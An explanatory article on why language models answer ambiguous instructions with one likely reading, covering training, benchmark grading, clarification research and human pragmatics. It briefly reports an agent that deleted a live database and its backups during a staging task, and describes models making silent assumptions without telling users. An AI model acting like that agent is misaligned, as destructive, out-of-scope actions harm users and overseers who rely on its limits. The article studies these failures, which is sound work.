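# How language models answer ambiguous instructions, and why the resulting errors are hard to notice

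## Ambiguous instructions and how a language model answers them

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. People write to these models in everyday language, which can often be understood in more than one way. A reading is one way of understanding an instruction, including the details it leaves unstated. An instruction is ambiguous if its wording allows two or more readings that call for different answers. It is underspecified if what it says is clear but it leaves out something that affects which answer is right.

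An office worker might send a colleague or a language model a spreadsheet with the request "Clean up the customer table before Friday's report." "Clean up" could mean removing duplicate entries, deleting rows with missing information, or putting dates and phone numbers into a standard format. Suppose the table has 1,000 rows, of which 40 repeat a customer already listed and another 120 lack a phone number. Removing the duplicates leaves 960 rows, deleting the incomplete rows leaves 880, and standardising the formats leaves all 1,000. Each is competent work, but Friday's report will show a different number of customers in each case.

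The intended reading is the one the writer had in mind, and the words alone do not determine it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the view that when a word or sentence could express several things, the speaker's intention determines which one it expresses. Sometimes the writer has no such intention. The office worker may want the table to look better and may never have thought about rows without phone numbers.

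### From a request to an answer

A model's software first splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. For the phrase "The cat sat on the", Argonne National Laboratory's teaching slides, *LLM Introduction* (2026), give "mat" a probability of 0.41, "floor" 0.19 and "sofa" 0.11, which leaves 0.29 for everything else. The program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

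Early tokens therefore narrow the range of likely later ones. Once a reply to the customer-table request begins "I removed the duplicate", words such as "rows" and "entries" become very likely, and a discussion of date formats becomes less likely. The loop does not require the program to list the possible readings and choose among them. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may include such a list. But they also produce the reasoning token by token, so the list appears only if it was likely at that point.

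The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of existing text. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares this to a person who hears "Mary had a little" and supplies "lamb". After each guess, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. It works out how much each of the model's weights (its internal numbers) contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens, according to slides from UT Austin.

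A language model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not yet act as an assistant. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows this by giving the same message to two versions of one model, one of which has had only pre-training. In the message, the writer feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The version with only pre-training just continues the message. Given the customer-table request, such a model might well add the next line of the office worker's email.

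Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the term for all the training that follows the large-scale text-prediction stage. Developers typically start with demonstrations of good answers, then collect judgements about which of several answers people prefer and adjust the weights to make answers of the preferred kind more probable. The model still draws one token at a time, but from a distribution that now favours complete, helpful-looking replies. The person who grades an answer is usually not the person who wrote the request, so when a request is ambiguous, the grader, like the model, often has to guess what the writer meant.

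An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or using websites. It runs the same loop, but some of its tokens form commands that a surrounding program (the harness) carries out. If a chat model misreads the customer-table request, it gives the office worker unsuitable advice, whereas an agent may already have deleted 120 customers from the table by the time it replies.

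### What an instruction can leave open

Researchers classify the gaps in instructions differently. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) uses four types. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) uses five, one of which covers vague or contradictory replies later in a conversation. Five kinds of gap in a single request are worth distinguishing, because a person would have to add something different to fill each one.

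Wording is ambiguous when a word or phrase has several meanings. "Bat" can be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and "clean up" can mean at least three operations on a table. Grammar can also make an instruction ambiguous. "Delete inactive customers and suppliers" could mean deleting all suppliers or only the inactive ones.

An unclear reference is an expression that could refer to more than one thing. "The customer table" is clear if a company has only one, but unclear if it also keeps last year's copy. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added unclear references to maintenance jobs for coding agents, using phrases such as "the old one" that matched several candidates. Pronouns can also be unclear. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025), a master's thesis on underspecified questions, asked the model Llama 3.3 "When did we become a unified country?" The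 model took "we" to mean the United States and answered accordingly. This is a silent assumption, in which the model chooses a reading or fills in a missing detail without telling the user.

Some instructions are missing a detail that the answer depends on. Nobody can answer "What's the capital?" without knowing which country is meant. Even if the office worker did want incomplete rows deleted, the request doesn't specify which columns must be filled in. A missing fax number is probably harmless, unlike a missing customer name.

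An unstated constraint is a rule about how to do the work that is missing from the instruction. The office worker may assume that nobody will delete a row without keeping a backup. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers run tests. The instruction did not confine the agent to that environment, and the agent deleted the live database and its backups.

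Gaps of this kind are awkward because the work can go ahead without the missing rule. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, wrote 48 computer tasks in a complete version and in six versions with something vague or missing, then ran five models in four harnesses on all of them. The results for three of the versions show the contrast:

| What the instruction contained | Runs that finished the task | Runs that finished and obeyed every rule |
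|---|---|---|
| Everything needed | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| No statement of the goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| No statement of the constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The zero does not measure disobedience, because agents were scored on rules that the instruction no longer contained. The middle column is more informative because it shows that most runs stalled when the goal was missing, which a user would notice, while agents finished as often as before when the constraints were missing.

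An unstated purpose is a reason for the request that the user leaves out. Duplicates matter most if Friday's report is for counting customers, but address format matters more if it is for a mailing. Knowing the purpose can fill several other gaps at once, which may be why it helps coding agents. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) gave four models requests for new software features with and without the user's motivation. Leaving out the motivation lowered the share of working solutions by 3.4 percentage points on average, although the drop was clear for only one of the four models individually.

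False premises and conflicting instructions resemble ambiguity but need a different remedy. A false premise is a mistaken belief built into the request, as in "Delete the duplicates that Tuesday's import created" when Tuesday's import never ran. Conflicting instructions cannot all be satisfied, as in "Remove every duplicate, but don't delete any rows." Both requests may be clear, whereas an ambiguous request has several readings that a model could carry out. The user can resolve an ambiguity by saying which reading they meant. To resolve the other two faults, the user has to learn that the premise is false or give up one of the conflicting instructions. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of when models should decline to answer, puts ambiguity, missing information, false premises and contradictions in separate categories because each calls for its own kind of refusal.

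In *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), software engineers read 100 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They judged 24 of the opening instructions incomplete, 14 incorrect and another 9 both. As an example of an incorrect instruction, the paper describes a user who sees an error about a missing software package and asks the agent to reinstall it, when the package is already installed and the program is running in the wrong environment. The combined figure of 47% probably overstates the problem for sessions in general, because the sample contained only sessions of more than eight turns, and a poor opening instruction can make a session longer.

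### How common such requests are

The best-known measurement of how often questions are ambiguous predates chat assistants. For *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), paid annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. In the portions of the data that two annotators and a checker reviewed, more than half of the questions had at least two distinct answers. In the rest, where one annotator worked alone and probably missed some answers, the share was 47%.

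The question of when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out has two answers, because it premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Min and colleagues found many questions like this, which look clear until somebody reads about the subject. People who ask because they don't know the answer can't easily tell that there are two.

That example also shows how strict the standard was, since many people who ask about a film's release would be content with either date. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle consider this notion of ambiguity much finer-grained than the one in other datasets. Partly for that reason, they left the AmbigQA questions out of the main set on which they tested how well language models spot underspecified questions. Using a language model as the classifier, they labelled between 16% and 53% of the questions in each of four other collections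 as underspecified. These figures are rough, because the classifier agreed with expert labels only about three-quarters of the time. The share clearly depends on where the questions come from and on how much the possible answers must differ for a question to count.

Requests to today's assistants are often just as bare. Kim and colleagues examined the opening requests of 718 real sessions with coding agents. In 88% of them, the user stated only the problem or the feature wanted, sometimes with a little extra context such as a link, as in "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Only 5% gave the desired behaviour or the motivation. A short request is not always underspecified, because an agent can often work out much of the rest from the code, but not always. When the researchers removed the description of the desired behaviour from bug reports, the share of bugs that four models fixed fell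 by 8 percentage points on average. The four did not include the strongest models of the time, which may cope better.

There is less evidence about ordinary chat. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) had GPT-4o label 500 short English questions from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and it marked more than 75% as underspecified. Their definition is broad enough to include "Why do people lie?", so the figure is better evidence that users leave a lot unspecified than that three in four answers miss what the user wanted.

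### Three claims to test

Requests like the one about the customer table are common, and models usually reply to them fluently. Whether this matters depends on three claims.

1. Models answer a likely reading instead of recovering the intended one. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, describe models as often committing to one interpretation implicitly. There are exceptions: in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models sought clarification on about a third of the prompts that lacked a referent. Correct answers are weak evidence either way, because the likely reading and the intended one are often the same. The informative cases are those where they differ.

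2. People use context differently. A colleague who receives the customer-table request may remember that last month's report counted some customers twice. Huang argues that people can afford to leave things unsaid because they share this sort of background, to which a model has at best limited access. But people do not always stop to check either. In a building task that *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines, a human builder acted on the words "the same thing" without asking, and only then discovered how much work had to be mirrored. Any difference between people and models must therefore lie in more than a readiness to ask.

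3. The resulting errors are harder to notice than a crash, a refusal or a garbled reply. A tidy table of 880 rows bears no mark of the 120 customers who are no longer in it, and a user who asks about an unfamiliar subject may not know enough to spot a wrong assumption. That makes the claim plausible. Testing it takes evidence about what users and reviewers actually catch.

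## Why the likeliest reading can be the wrong one

Suppose 100 office workers send a model the customer-table request in the same words. Fifty want it to remove duplicates, 30 want it to delete incomplete rows, and 20 want it to standardise the formats. The model receives the same text every time, so its chance of doing each task is the same for every worker.

### A sum over readings

The probability of a given answer is a sum with one term for each reading:

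P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(reading | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reading)

The prompt is the text the model receives, the vertical bar means "given", and Σ means "add up the products for all readings". Suppose that half the time the model takes "clean up" to mean removing duplicates, and that when it does, it produces the correct 960-row table nine times out of ten. That reading contributes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the probability of the 960-row table. The other two readings contribute nothing, because they lead to tables of 880 and 1,000 rows.

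This description is useful even if the model contains no list of readings. Anyone can run the model on the same request many times, sort the answers by the reading they fit, and treat each reading's share of the answers as its weight. Some answers need their own category, since the model might both remove duplicates and standardise formats, or it might reply with a clarifying question.

These weights describe the model, whereas the 50, 30 and 20 describe the users. We can find how many users get what they meant by multiplying the number who hold each reading by the chance that the model acts on it, then adding the results. The table shows the totals for two policies, assuming the model carries out every job correctly.

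| What the user means | Users | Served if the model always removes duplicates | Served if the model chooses in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 50 | 50 | 50 × 0.5 = 25 |
| Delete incomplete rows | 30 | 0 | 30 × 0.3 = 9 |
| Standardise formats | 20 | 0 | 20 × 0.2 = 4 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 38 |

Choosing readings in proportion to how many people intend them serves fewer people than always choosing the most common one, though it may sound fairer. No other split between the readings can serve more than 50 people, because the total is always a weighted average of 50, 30 and 20, which cannot exceed the largest of them. A bad split can serve far fewer. For example, a model that always standardises the formats serves only 20.

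Knowing more about the population does not raise this ceiling. Even with exact figures for the split, neither a model nor a human colleague could tell from the words alone whether the worker writing now belongs to the 50.

Information about the particular user helps. Suppose the request also mentions that last month's customer count was too high, and that 90 of every 100 people who would add this sentence want duplicates removed. Always removing duplicates now gives those 90 what they want, but the other ten still get a competent answer to a request they didn't intend.

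A pre-trained model learns from text whose writers may differ from the people who now send it requests. Post-training then changes the model's weights. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities for its answers matched how often those answers were right, and afterwards they matched less well. If readings of an instruction behave like multiple-choice answers, which nobody has shown, a pre-trained model would choose each reading roughly in proportion to how often it is right, and post-training could make the model choose the same reading every time.

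In the table, always choosing the most common reading raises the number of users who get what they meant from 38 to 50. But it also means that the other users gain nothing by trying the same instruction again. A worker who wants standard formats has a one-in-five chance on each try with the proportional model, but no chance with the model that always chooses the most common reading until they change the wording.

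### Training that favours an answer

A clarifying question could do better than any guess. If all 100 workers answered it and the model then did each job properly, all 100 would get what they wanted, though each would need an extra exchange. Yet models seldom ask. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions, the models typically gave some answer more than 95% of the time.

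Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the cause is how developers collect preferences. A rater usually reads the conversation so far and ranks several candidates for the model's next message, without seeing what would have followed a question. A finished table looks more helpful than a question that seems to delay the answer, so raters may come to prefer what the paper calls "complete but presumptuous answers".

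Pooling the raters' judgements can make this worse. Suppose ten raters are split among the three readings in the same proportions as the office workers, and the developer keeps only the most popular choice. The training data then show that raters preferred removing duplicates, but not that five of the ten read the instruction differently.

Zhang and colleagues tried letting the conversation run on before anyone judged it. They used questions for which annotators had already found several answers, and created one simulated user, a language model playing the part of a user, for each answer. The procedure has four steps:

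1. The model proposes some clarifying questions and some direct answers.
2. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question in a way that fits the answer they expect.
3. The model answers each user in the light of that reply.
4. A clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they expected, and a direct answer scores the share of users whom it satisfies at once.

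With one simulated user for each reading of the customer-table request, a direct answer would score 1/3 and a good question could score 1. Ties go to the direct answer, so asking about a request that is already clear gains nothing.

Three small models trained on these scores did 4–5% better than models trained on conventional preferences, measured by whether each simulated user got the expected answer. So the way developers assign preferences affects the result, at least for short factual questions and models with seven or eight billion parameters. The experiment does not show that conventional preferences are why commercial assistants seldom ask for clarification, and the paper presents that explanation as speculation.

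*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence about the effect of preference training. It studies grounding acts, such as asking "What do you mean?" or saying "I understand", which people use to build common ground, the knowledge they share and know they share. Models produced fewer of these acts than people did, and training on preference data reduced the number further. These results are from 2023, so the effect may be larger or smaller today. Separately, training on people's approval may also make wrong answers more persuasive.

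### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers also judge their models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues compare them to an exam that gives zero marks for both a blank and a wrong answer. A student with a 10% chance of guessing correctly expects 0.1 marks from a guess and none from a blank, so should always guess.

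Kalai and colleagues prove that if a grader can give only 1 or 0, and always gives 0 for declining to answer, then declining is never the best choice, whatever the model's chances of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for "I don't know". Such marking gives no credit for "it depends" or a request for clarification either. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which model to release, so the incentive to guess can affect a model even if nobody trains it on the benchmark itself.

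*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still answered a slightly higher percentage of the questions correctly.

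As a remedy, the 2025 paper proposes taking marks off for errors and telling the model how many. Suppose the instructions say to answer only if confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). A model that is right with probability *p* then raises its expected score by answering only if *p* is greater than *t*.

For the customer-table request, the best guess has a *p* of 0.5:

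| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary right-or-wrong marking) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 |

The scoring rule also affects whether a safety measure looks worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but also reduced correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro's share of correct answers, for example, fell from 71% to 61%, but its average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 under a rule that deducted one point for each error. A developer who looked only at the percentage correct would have dropped the measure.

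### From missing facts to missing intent

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper on hallucinations, which are plausible false statements, explicitly excludes misread intentions. In its example, a user who means landlines asks about phones and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nobody can detect the mistake from the question and answer alone, so it falls outside the paper's definition of an error.

The pre-training part of the argument therefore does not apply to ambiguous instructions. It shows that a model that has learned the general pattern of its training text will still make mistakes about arbitrary facts the text rarely mentions. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. What an office worker means by "clean up" this Thursday is a different kind of fact, because no training text contains it and a web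 search will not find it.

The argument about grading applies much better to ambiguous instructions. It requires only that the grader gives 1 or 0 and that the model cannot be sure which answers will get a 1. The model may be unsure about the facts or about which reading the grader has in mind. If there is a 50% chance that the grader wants the duplicates gone, removing them has an expected score of 0.5 and asking has a score of 0.

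Grading a single reply probably undervalues clarifying questions even more than it undervalues "I don't know", because a question can lead to a fully correct answer a moment later, while "I don't know" leaves the user without one. But people who write benchmarks generally try to give each question one right answer, so any effect on ambiguous requests would have to come from a general habit of guessing that the model carries over from clear ones. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive to guess exists, but they do not measure how much of this habit it explains.

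Asking a model the same question twice can reveal that it is unsure of a fact such as a birthday, because it will often give two different dates. This check works less well for ambiguous instructions. A model that always takes "clean up" to mean removing duplicates will give consistent answers, even though half the workers meant something else.

Abbreviations fall between the two problems, because the user may know which field they mean and not say so. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers. ChatGPT mentioned that the meaning depends on context, but it offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings and did not ask what the context was.

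Training experiments show that the way a model is scored affects how readily it answers or declines. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and varied the penalty for declining an answerable one. The model was best at recognising unanswerable questions and explaining what was wrong with them when there was no penalty. But it also declined many answerable questions, and its accuracy on those fell sharply. The heaviest penalty tested restored much of that accuracy, and the model still did well on the unanswerable questions.

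*When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a scoring system designed for requests with missing details. A model loses 2 points if it answers when it should still be gathering information, and 0.8 if it asks about something irrelevant. It gains 0.8 for a question that covers some of the missing details and 1 for a question that covers them all. Under right-or-wrong marking, the early answer is the only one of these moves that could earn any points.

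*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) also penalises irrelevant questions, but it keeps the penalty low at the start of a conversation and raises it as the user reveals more. The stated reason is that a flat penalty would push models back towards making assumptions.

### How often the default is right

Guessing matters because models don't reliably guess well. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They looked at the standing instructions that developers write for an application, such as a travel adviser, that serves many different users.

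The researchers compiled 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements and left out the other ten. Automatic checkers, which agreed with human judges about 96% of the time, then tested whether the answers met each requirement. The main comparison used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini.

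In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Post-training probably explains much of the difference, because most users want a readable layout and developers can train for that once, whereas a weather warning matters only to some travellers in some months.

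When an instruction left out a requirement, models met it 22.6% less often on average. The model with the most built-in reasoning, o3-mini, reliably met 44.7% of unstated requirements, somewhat more than the others. Newer models may well do better.

Good defaults were also unstable. The rate at which a model met a given requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the prompts did not state it. Updating the model could change the defaults too. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for it. Across the updates that Yang and colleagues studied, the rate at which models met a requirement fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones.

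An update can change how much weight a model gives each reading of a prompt, even when the prompt and the developer's wishes stay the same. A developer who left out a requirement because the model already met it may find that the next version does not. Stating every requirement does not fully solve this problem. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

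A language model extracted or proposed the study's requirements, and each stayed on the list if at least one of three annotators thought it important. The 41.1% therefore measures how often a default satisfies a requirement that somebody might reasonably have, rather than how often a model does what a particular person meant.

### Recovering a task through conversation

In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) fixed the intended task in advance so they could check whether a model found it. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of a situation in which someone must act without seeing everything that matters. Here, the user's task is hidden. The model sees only the conversation, and at each turn it can either keep talking or commit to starting work.

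In one case, the intended task is to buy a particular toy excavator. The simulated user has the full description but opens with "I need something to keep him busy" and reveals more as the conversation goes on. After every turn, the researchers have the model rank 15 candidate products in a separate conversation. The model succeeds if the right product is ranked first when it commits. A random choice would succeed about 7% of the time.

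With vague openings like this one, 14 models found the right task in an average of 22% of shopping conversations, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line tasks. The same models all scored between 81% and 88% on a shopping test with complete descriptions, so poor shopping skills do not explain the 22%. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the figures probably understate what they could do.

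Some models committed to a product very early, including GPT-5.4, which did so after about one or two turns in all three settings. But longer conversations did not guarantee success, because a model also has to ask questions that help it tell the candidate products apart. The small model Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine turns and found the right product only 16% of the time.

Fifty people then took the assistant's place and found the right product 48% of the time. Their task was easier, with more specific openings and only five products, so this figure shouldn't be compared with the 22% above. On the same five products, the typical model managed about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, managed 37%. The margins of error are wide enough that the people's lead over GLM-5.1 could be chance, but their lead over the typical model is more convincing.

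Dai and colleagues also gave the models transcripts of the people's conversations and had the models choose a product based on them. The typical success rate rose to 49.5%, and eight of the 14 models did better than the people who had held the conversations. The models could work out what the user wanted once somebody had asked the right questions, but they had difficulty getting that information themselves.

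Training Qwen3.5-9B with a reward for ranking the right product highly and a small penalty for each turn raised its success rate on vague shopping requests from 15% to 24%. The share of conversations in which it was confidently wrong fell from 53% to 19%, mostly because it became unsure in cases where it had been confident and wrong. That is useful if the model then tells the user it is unsure. The experiment covered only one small model and one kind of task.

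### Guessing as a form of understanding

One could object that completing text plausibly and recovering an intention are not really different. People also have no direct access to a speaker's mind, so they infer what the speaker probably meant. If a model infers from "last month's count was too high" that the worker wants the duplicates removed, it seems arbitrary to call this mere prediction when we would say that a colleague who made the same inference understood the request.

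The objection is largely right. Kalai and colleagues make a related point about autocomplete. They argue that, from a statistical point of view, producing one word at a time is no more significant in a model than in a human speaker. The transcript experiment also counts against the idea that models can only continue text and not infer what someone wants. How a model produces its answer does not show whether it has worked out what the person intended.

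But the objection does not help the 50 workers who meant something other than duplicates. If two people send identical text and mean different things, any interpreter, human or model, that gives both the same answer, based on a single reading, must fail one of them, however good its inference. A better interpreter can look for evidence beyond the words of the request, and hold back or ask when that evidence is not enough.

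A researcher can test whether a model is responding to the user's purpose by keeping the request fixed and changing what the model learns about the user. If a note about inflated customer counts leads the model to remove duplicates, and a note about a mailing leads it to standardise addresses, it is responding to the user's purpose. If it does the same thing in both cases, it is following its default. The researcher can then remove the notes and see whether the model asks what the user wants, mentions its assumption, or picks a reading without saying so.

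Models can recover the intended reading of a request when the conversation contains enough evidence of it, so the claim that they answer a likely reading instead is too broad. It holds better for requests that leave several readings open, where models often go ahead with one of them.

### Users who have not decided

Everything so far assumes that the user has an intended reading. The position paper *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) argues that users often don't have one yet. People tend to start with a rough idea and clarify it as they work, compare options and see drafts. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, then falls asleep while it floods the room.

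In the paper's account, most work on clarifying questions treats the user as someone who knows exactly what they want and has merely failed to say it. A model that answers an undecided user does not misread an intention. It makes a decision that the user had not yet reached. Jo and colleagues describe three things that can follow:

- The model carries out the request before the user has worked out what they want, which they call premature execution.
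- The user is pleased with the result at the time, although it does not serve their longer-term goals (false satisfaction).
- The first answer shapes what the user thinks of next, so that they consider fewer alternatives (anchoring).

In the worked example, if some of the 50 "duplicates" workers had not thought about the matter, they had no fixed reading for the model to match. They might accept the 960-row table because they saw it, and would have accepted the 880-row table just as readily. Counting satisfied users would then make the model look better at inferring intentions than it is.

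It also exposes a limit in the study by Dai and colleagues. Their simulated user becomes more specific over time only by revealing details of a product that was fixed from the start, so it never makes a choice. They acknowledge that the simulation cannot capture real uncertainty about the task. Their check against real people covered only tasks those people had already completed, so it could not test the vaguest requests.

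The argument from unformed intentions rests mainly on earlier research into how people make decisions and use software. Jo and colleagues add a few worked examples using models trained with two methods meant to make them more collaborative. With one method, the model produced complete, polished work too early, and with the other, it asked generic questions that held the user up. These examples illustrate the problem but do not show how often it occurs. Many requests come from people who know what they want or would be happy with any reasonable version, and for them a quick answer is fine.

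A question such as "Which kind of clean-up do you mean?" may not help undecided users much, though, because it asks them to report a decision they have not made. Jo and colleagues propose that the model first estimate how far the user has got in deciding, and leave more of the choices to users at the early stages. With the customer table, the model could explain that removing duplicates would leave 960 customers in Friday's report and deleting incomplete rows would leave 880. An office worker who has never thought about missing phone numbers can still say which report they need.

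## How people use context to settle what is meant

A colleague who receives the customer-table request reads the same eight words as a language model would. If the colleague is more likely to do what the office worker meant, it must be because they know more, reason better about what they know, or act differently when unsure. Research on human conversation covers all three.

### What a sentence says and what a speaker means

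The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished the literal meaning of a sentence from what a speaker means by it. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dinner guest who says "Pass the fish" when there are two fish dishes on the table. The sentence doesn't specify which dish, but you would probably pass the one nearer to you, because the guest would be unlikely to ask for a dish they could reach themselves.

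In a 1975 paper, Grice explained such inferences by supposing that listeners expect speakers to cooperate. He stated these expectations as maxims: be truthful, give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, be relevant, and be clear and brief. When a remark taken literally seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a meaning that would satisfy it. A colleague might reason this way about the words "before Friday's report". If the worker mentioned the report for a reason, the clean-up is probably for the report, so the colleague can ask what the report needs.

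A speaker can cancel an inference of this kind without contradicting themselves. The guest can add "the one by me, it's too hot to lift" without taking back "Pass the fish". It therefore helps a listener to remember which parts of an instruction the speaker said and which parts the listener filled in, because the filled-in parts are the first to check if the work turns out wrong.

### Common ground

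The fish inference works only if both people can see the dishes and each knows that the other can. The psychologist Herbert Clark studied this shared background, or common ground. A natural definition of it requires an endless list of statements: I know the fact, I know that you know it, I know that you know that I know it, and so on. Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, points out that for two people the number of statements doubles at every level, and nobody can hold an infinite list in mind.

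Clark's solution is that people rely on a shared basis, such as an event they both witnessed. A fact is common ground for a group if some basis meets three conditions:

1. Everyone in the group has information that the basis holds.
2. The basis indicates to everyone that everyone has this information.
3. The basis indicates the fact to everyone.

Suppose the office worker and the colleague saw each other at a meeting where their manager complained that last month's report counted some customers twice. The worker can now write "clean up" and reasonably expect the colleague to think of duplicates. If the colleague had missed the meeting and read the minutes without telling anyone, both would know about the duplicates, but the worker would have no good reason to leave them out of the request.

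Clark distinguishes personal common ground, which comes from experiences people have had together, from communal common ground, which they infer from each other's nationality, profession or interests. When he learns that someone is an ophthalmologist, for example, he assumes she knows about eye diseases. A language model's training text contains much of what such communities know, so the model can often supply communal common ground. But it has no record of experiences people have shared, such as a meeting last month, unless someone provides one.

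### Checking and repairing understanding

People also build common ground as they talk. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer "no". In their account, Alan has not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara shows that she understood it. Every contribution has a presentation, in which one person says something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of understanding it.

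According to Clark and Brennan, people want positive evidence that they have been understood, not just an absence of complaints. Listeners provide it by saying "uh huh" or nodding, by continuing to pay attention, or by making an appropriate next move, such as answering a question. An answer also shows how the listener took the question. In a Marx Brothers scene they quote, Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he warns her that he is ticklish. She sees at once that he misunderstood and asks where he lives.

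A finished customer table is also an appropriate response, so the office worker has some reason to treat it as evidence that the model understood the request. But an 880-row table shows the chosen interpretation much less plainly than Chico's reply does, because the worker has to know or check how many rows there should be.

How much evidence of understanding people require depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan's criterion is that the understanding be "sufficient for current purposes". Someone taking down a book's identification number may repeat every character and wait for a "yes", which would be tiresome in casual talk.

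They also argue that people try to minimise the combined work of speaker and listener. Offering a rough description and letting the listener help often takes less joint effort than composing a perfect one. In one experiment, a person trying to identify an abstract figure for a partner said "the person ice skating that has two arms?" in a questioning tone, which invited the partner to object if that was not enough. Vague wording can therefore be sensible when the listener will help check what is meant. Someone who writes to a model in the same way saves effort only if the model guesses correctly or also helps check the meaning.

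### Considering what else the speaker could have said

Grice described these inferences in words. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the rational speech act model, which turns one kind of these inferences into a calculation. In one example, a speaker wants to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and may use only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The speaker says "blue". *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through this example in three steps.

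The first step is to imagine a literal listener, who considers only which objects fit the word. Two objects are blue, so this listener gives each a probability of 50%.

In the second step, an imagined speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object. For the blue circle, "circle" would succeed every time and "blue" half the time. The speaker chooses words in proportion to these chances, saying "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" would each succeed half the time, so the speaker says each with probability 1/2.

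In the third step, a listener who knows how this speaker chooses words works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(object | word) = P(word | object) × P(object) / Σ P(word | other object) × P(other object)

The sum in the denominator runs over all three objects. If the speaker was equally likely to want any of them, P(object) cancels out. The probability of the blue square is then 1/2 divided by (1/2 + 1/3), which is 60%.

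| Object | Literal listener, on hearing "blue" | Chance that a speaker who meant this object would say "blue" | Listener who reasons about the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 50% | 1/2 | 60% |
| Blue circle | 50% | 1/3 | 40% |
| Green square | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The listener favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle had a better word. The size of the effect depends on how consistently speakers pick the best word. If they choose words in proportion to each word's success rate squared, someone who means the circle says "blue" only one time in five, and the listener's probability for the square rises to about 71%.

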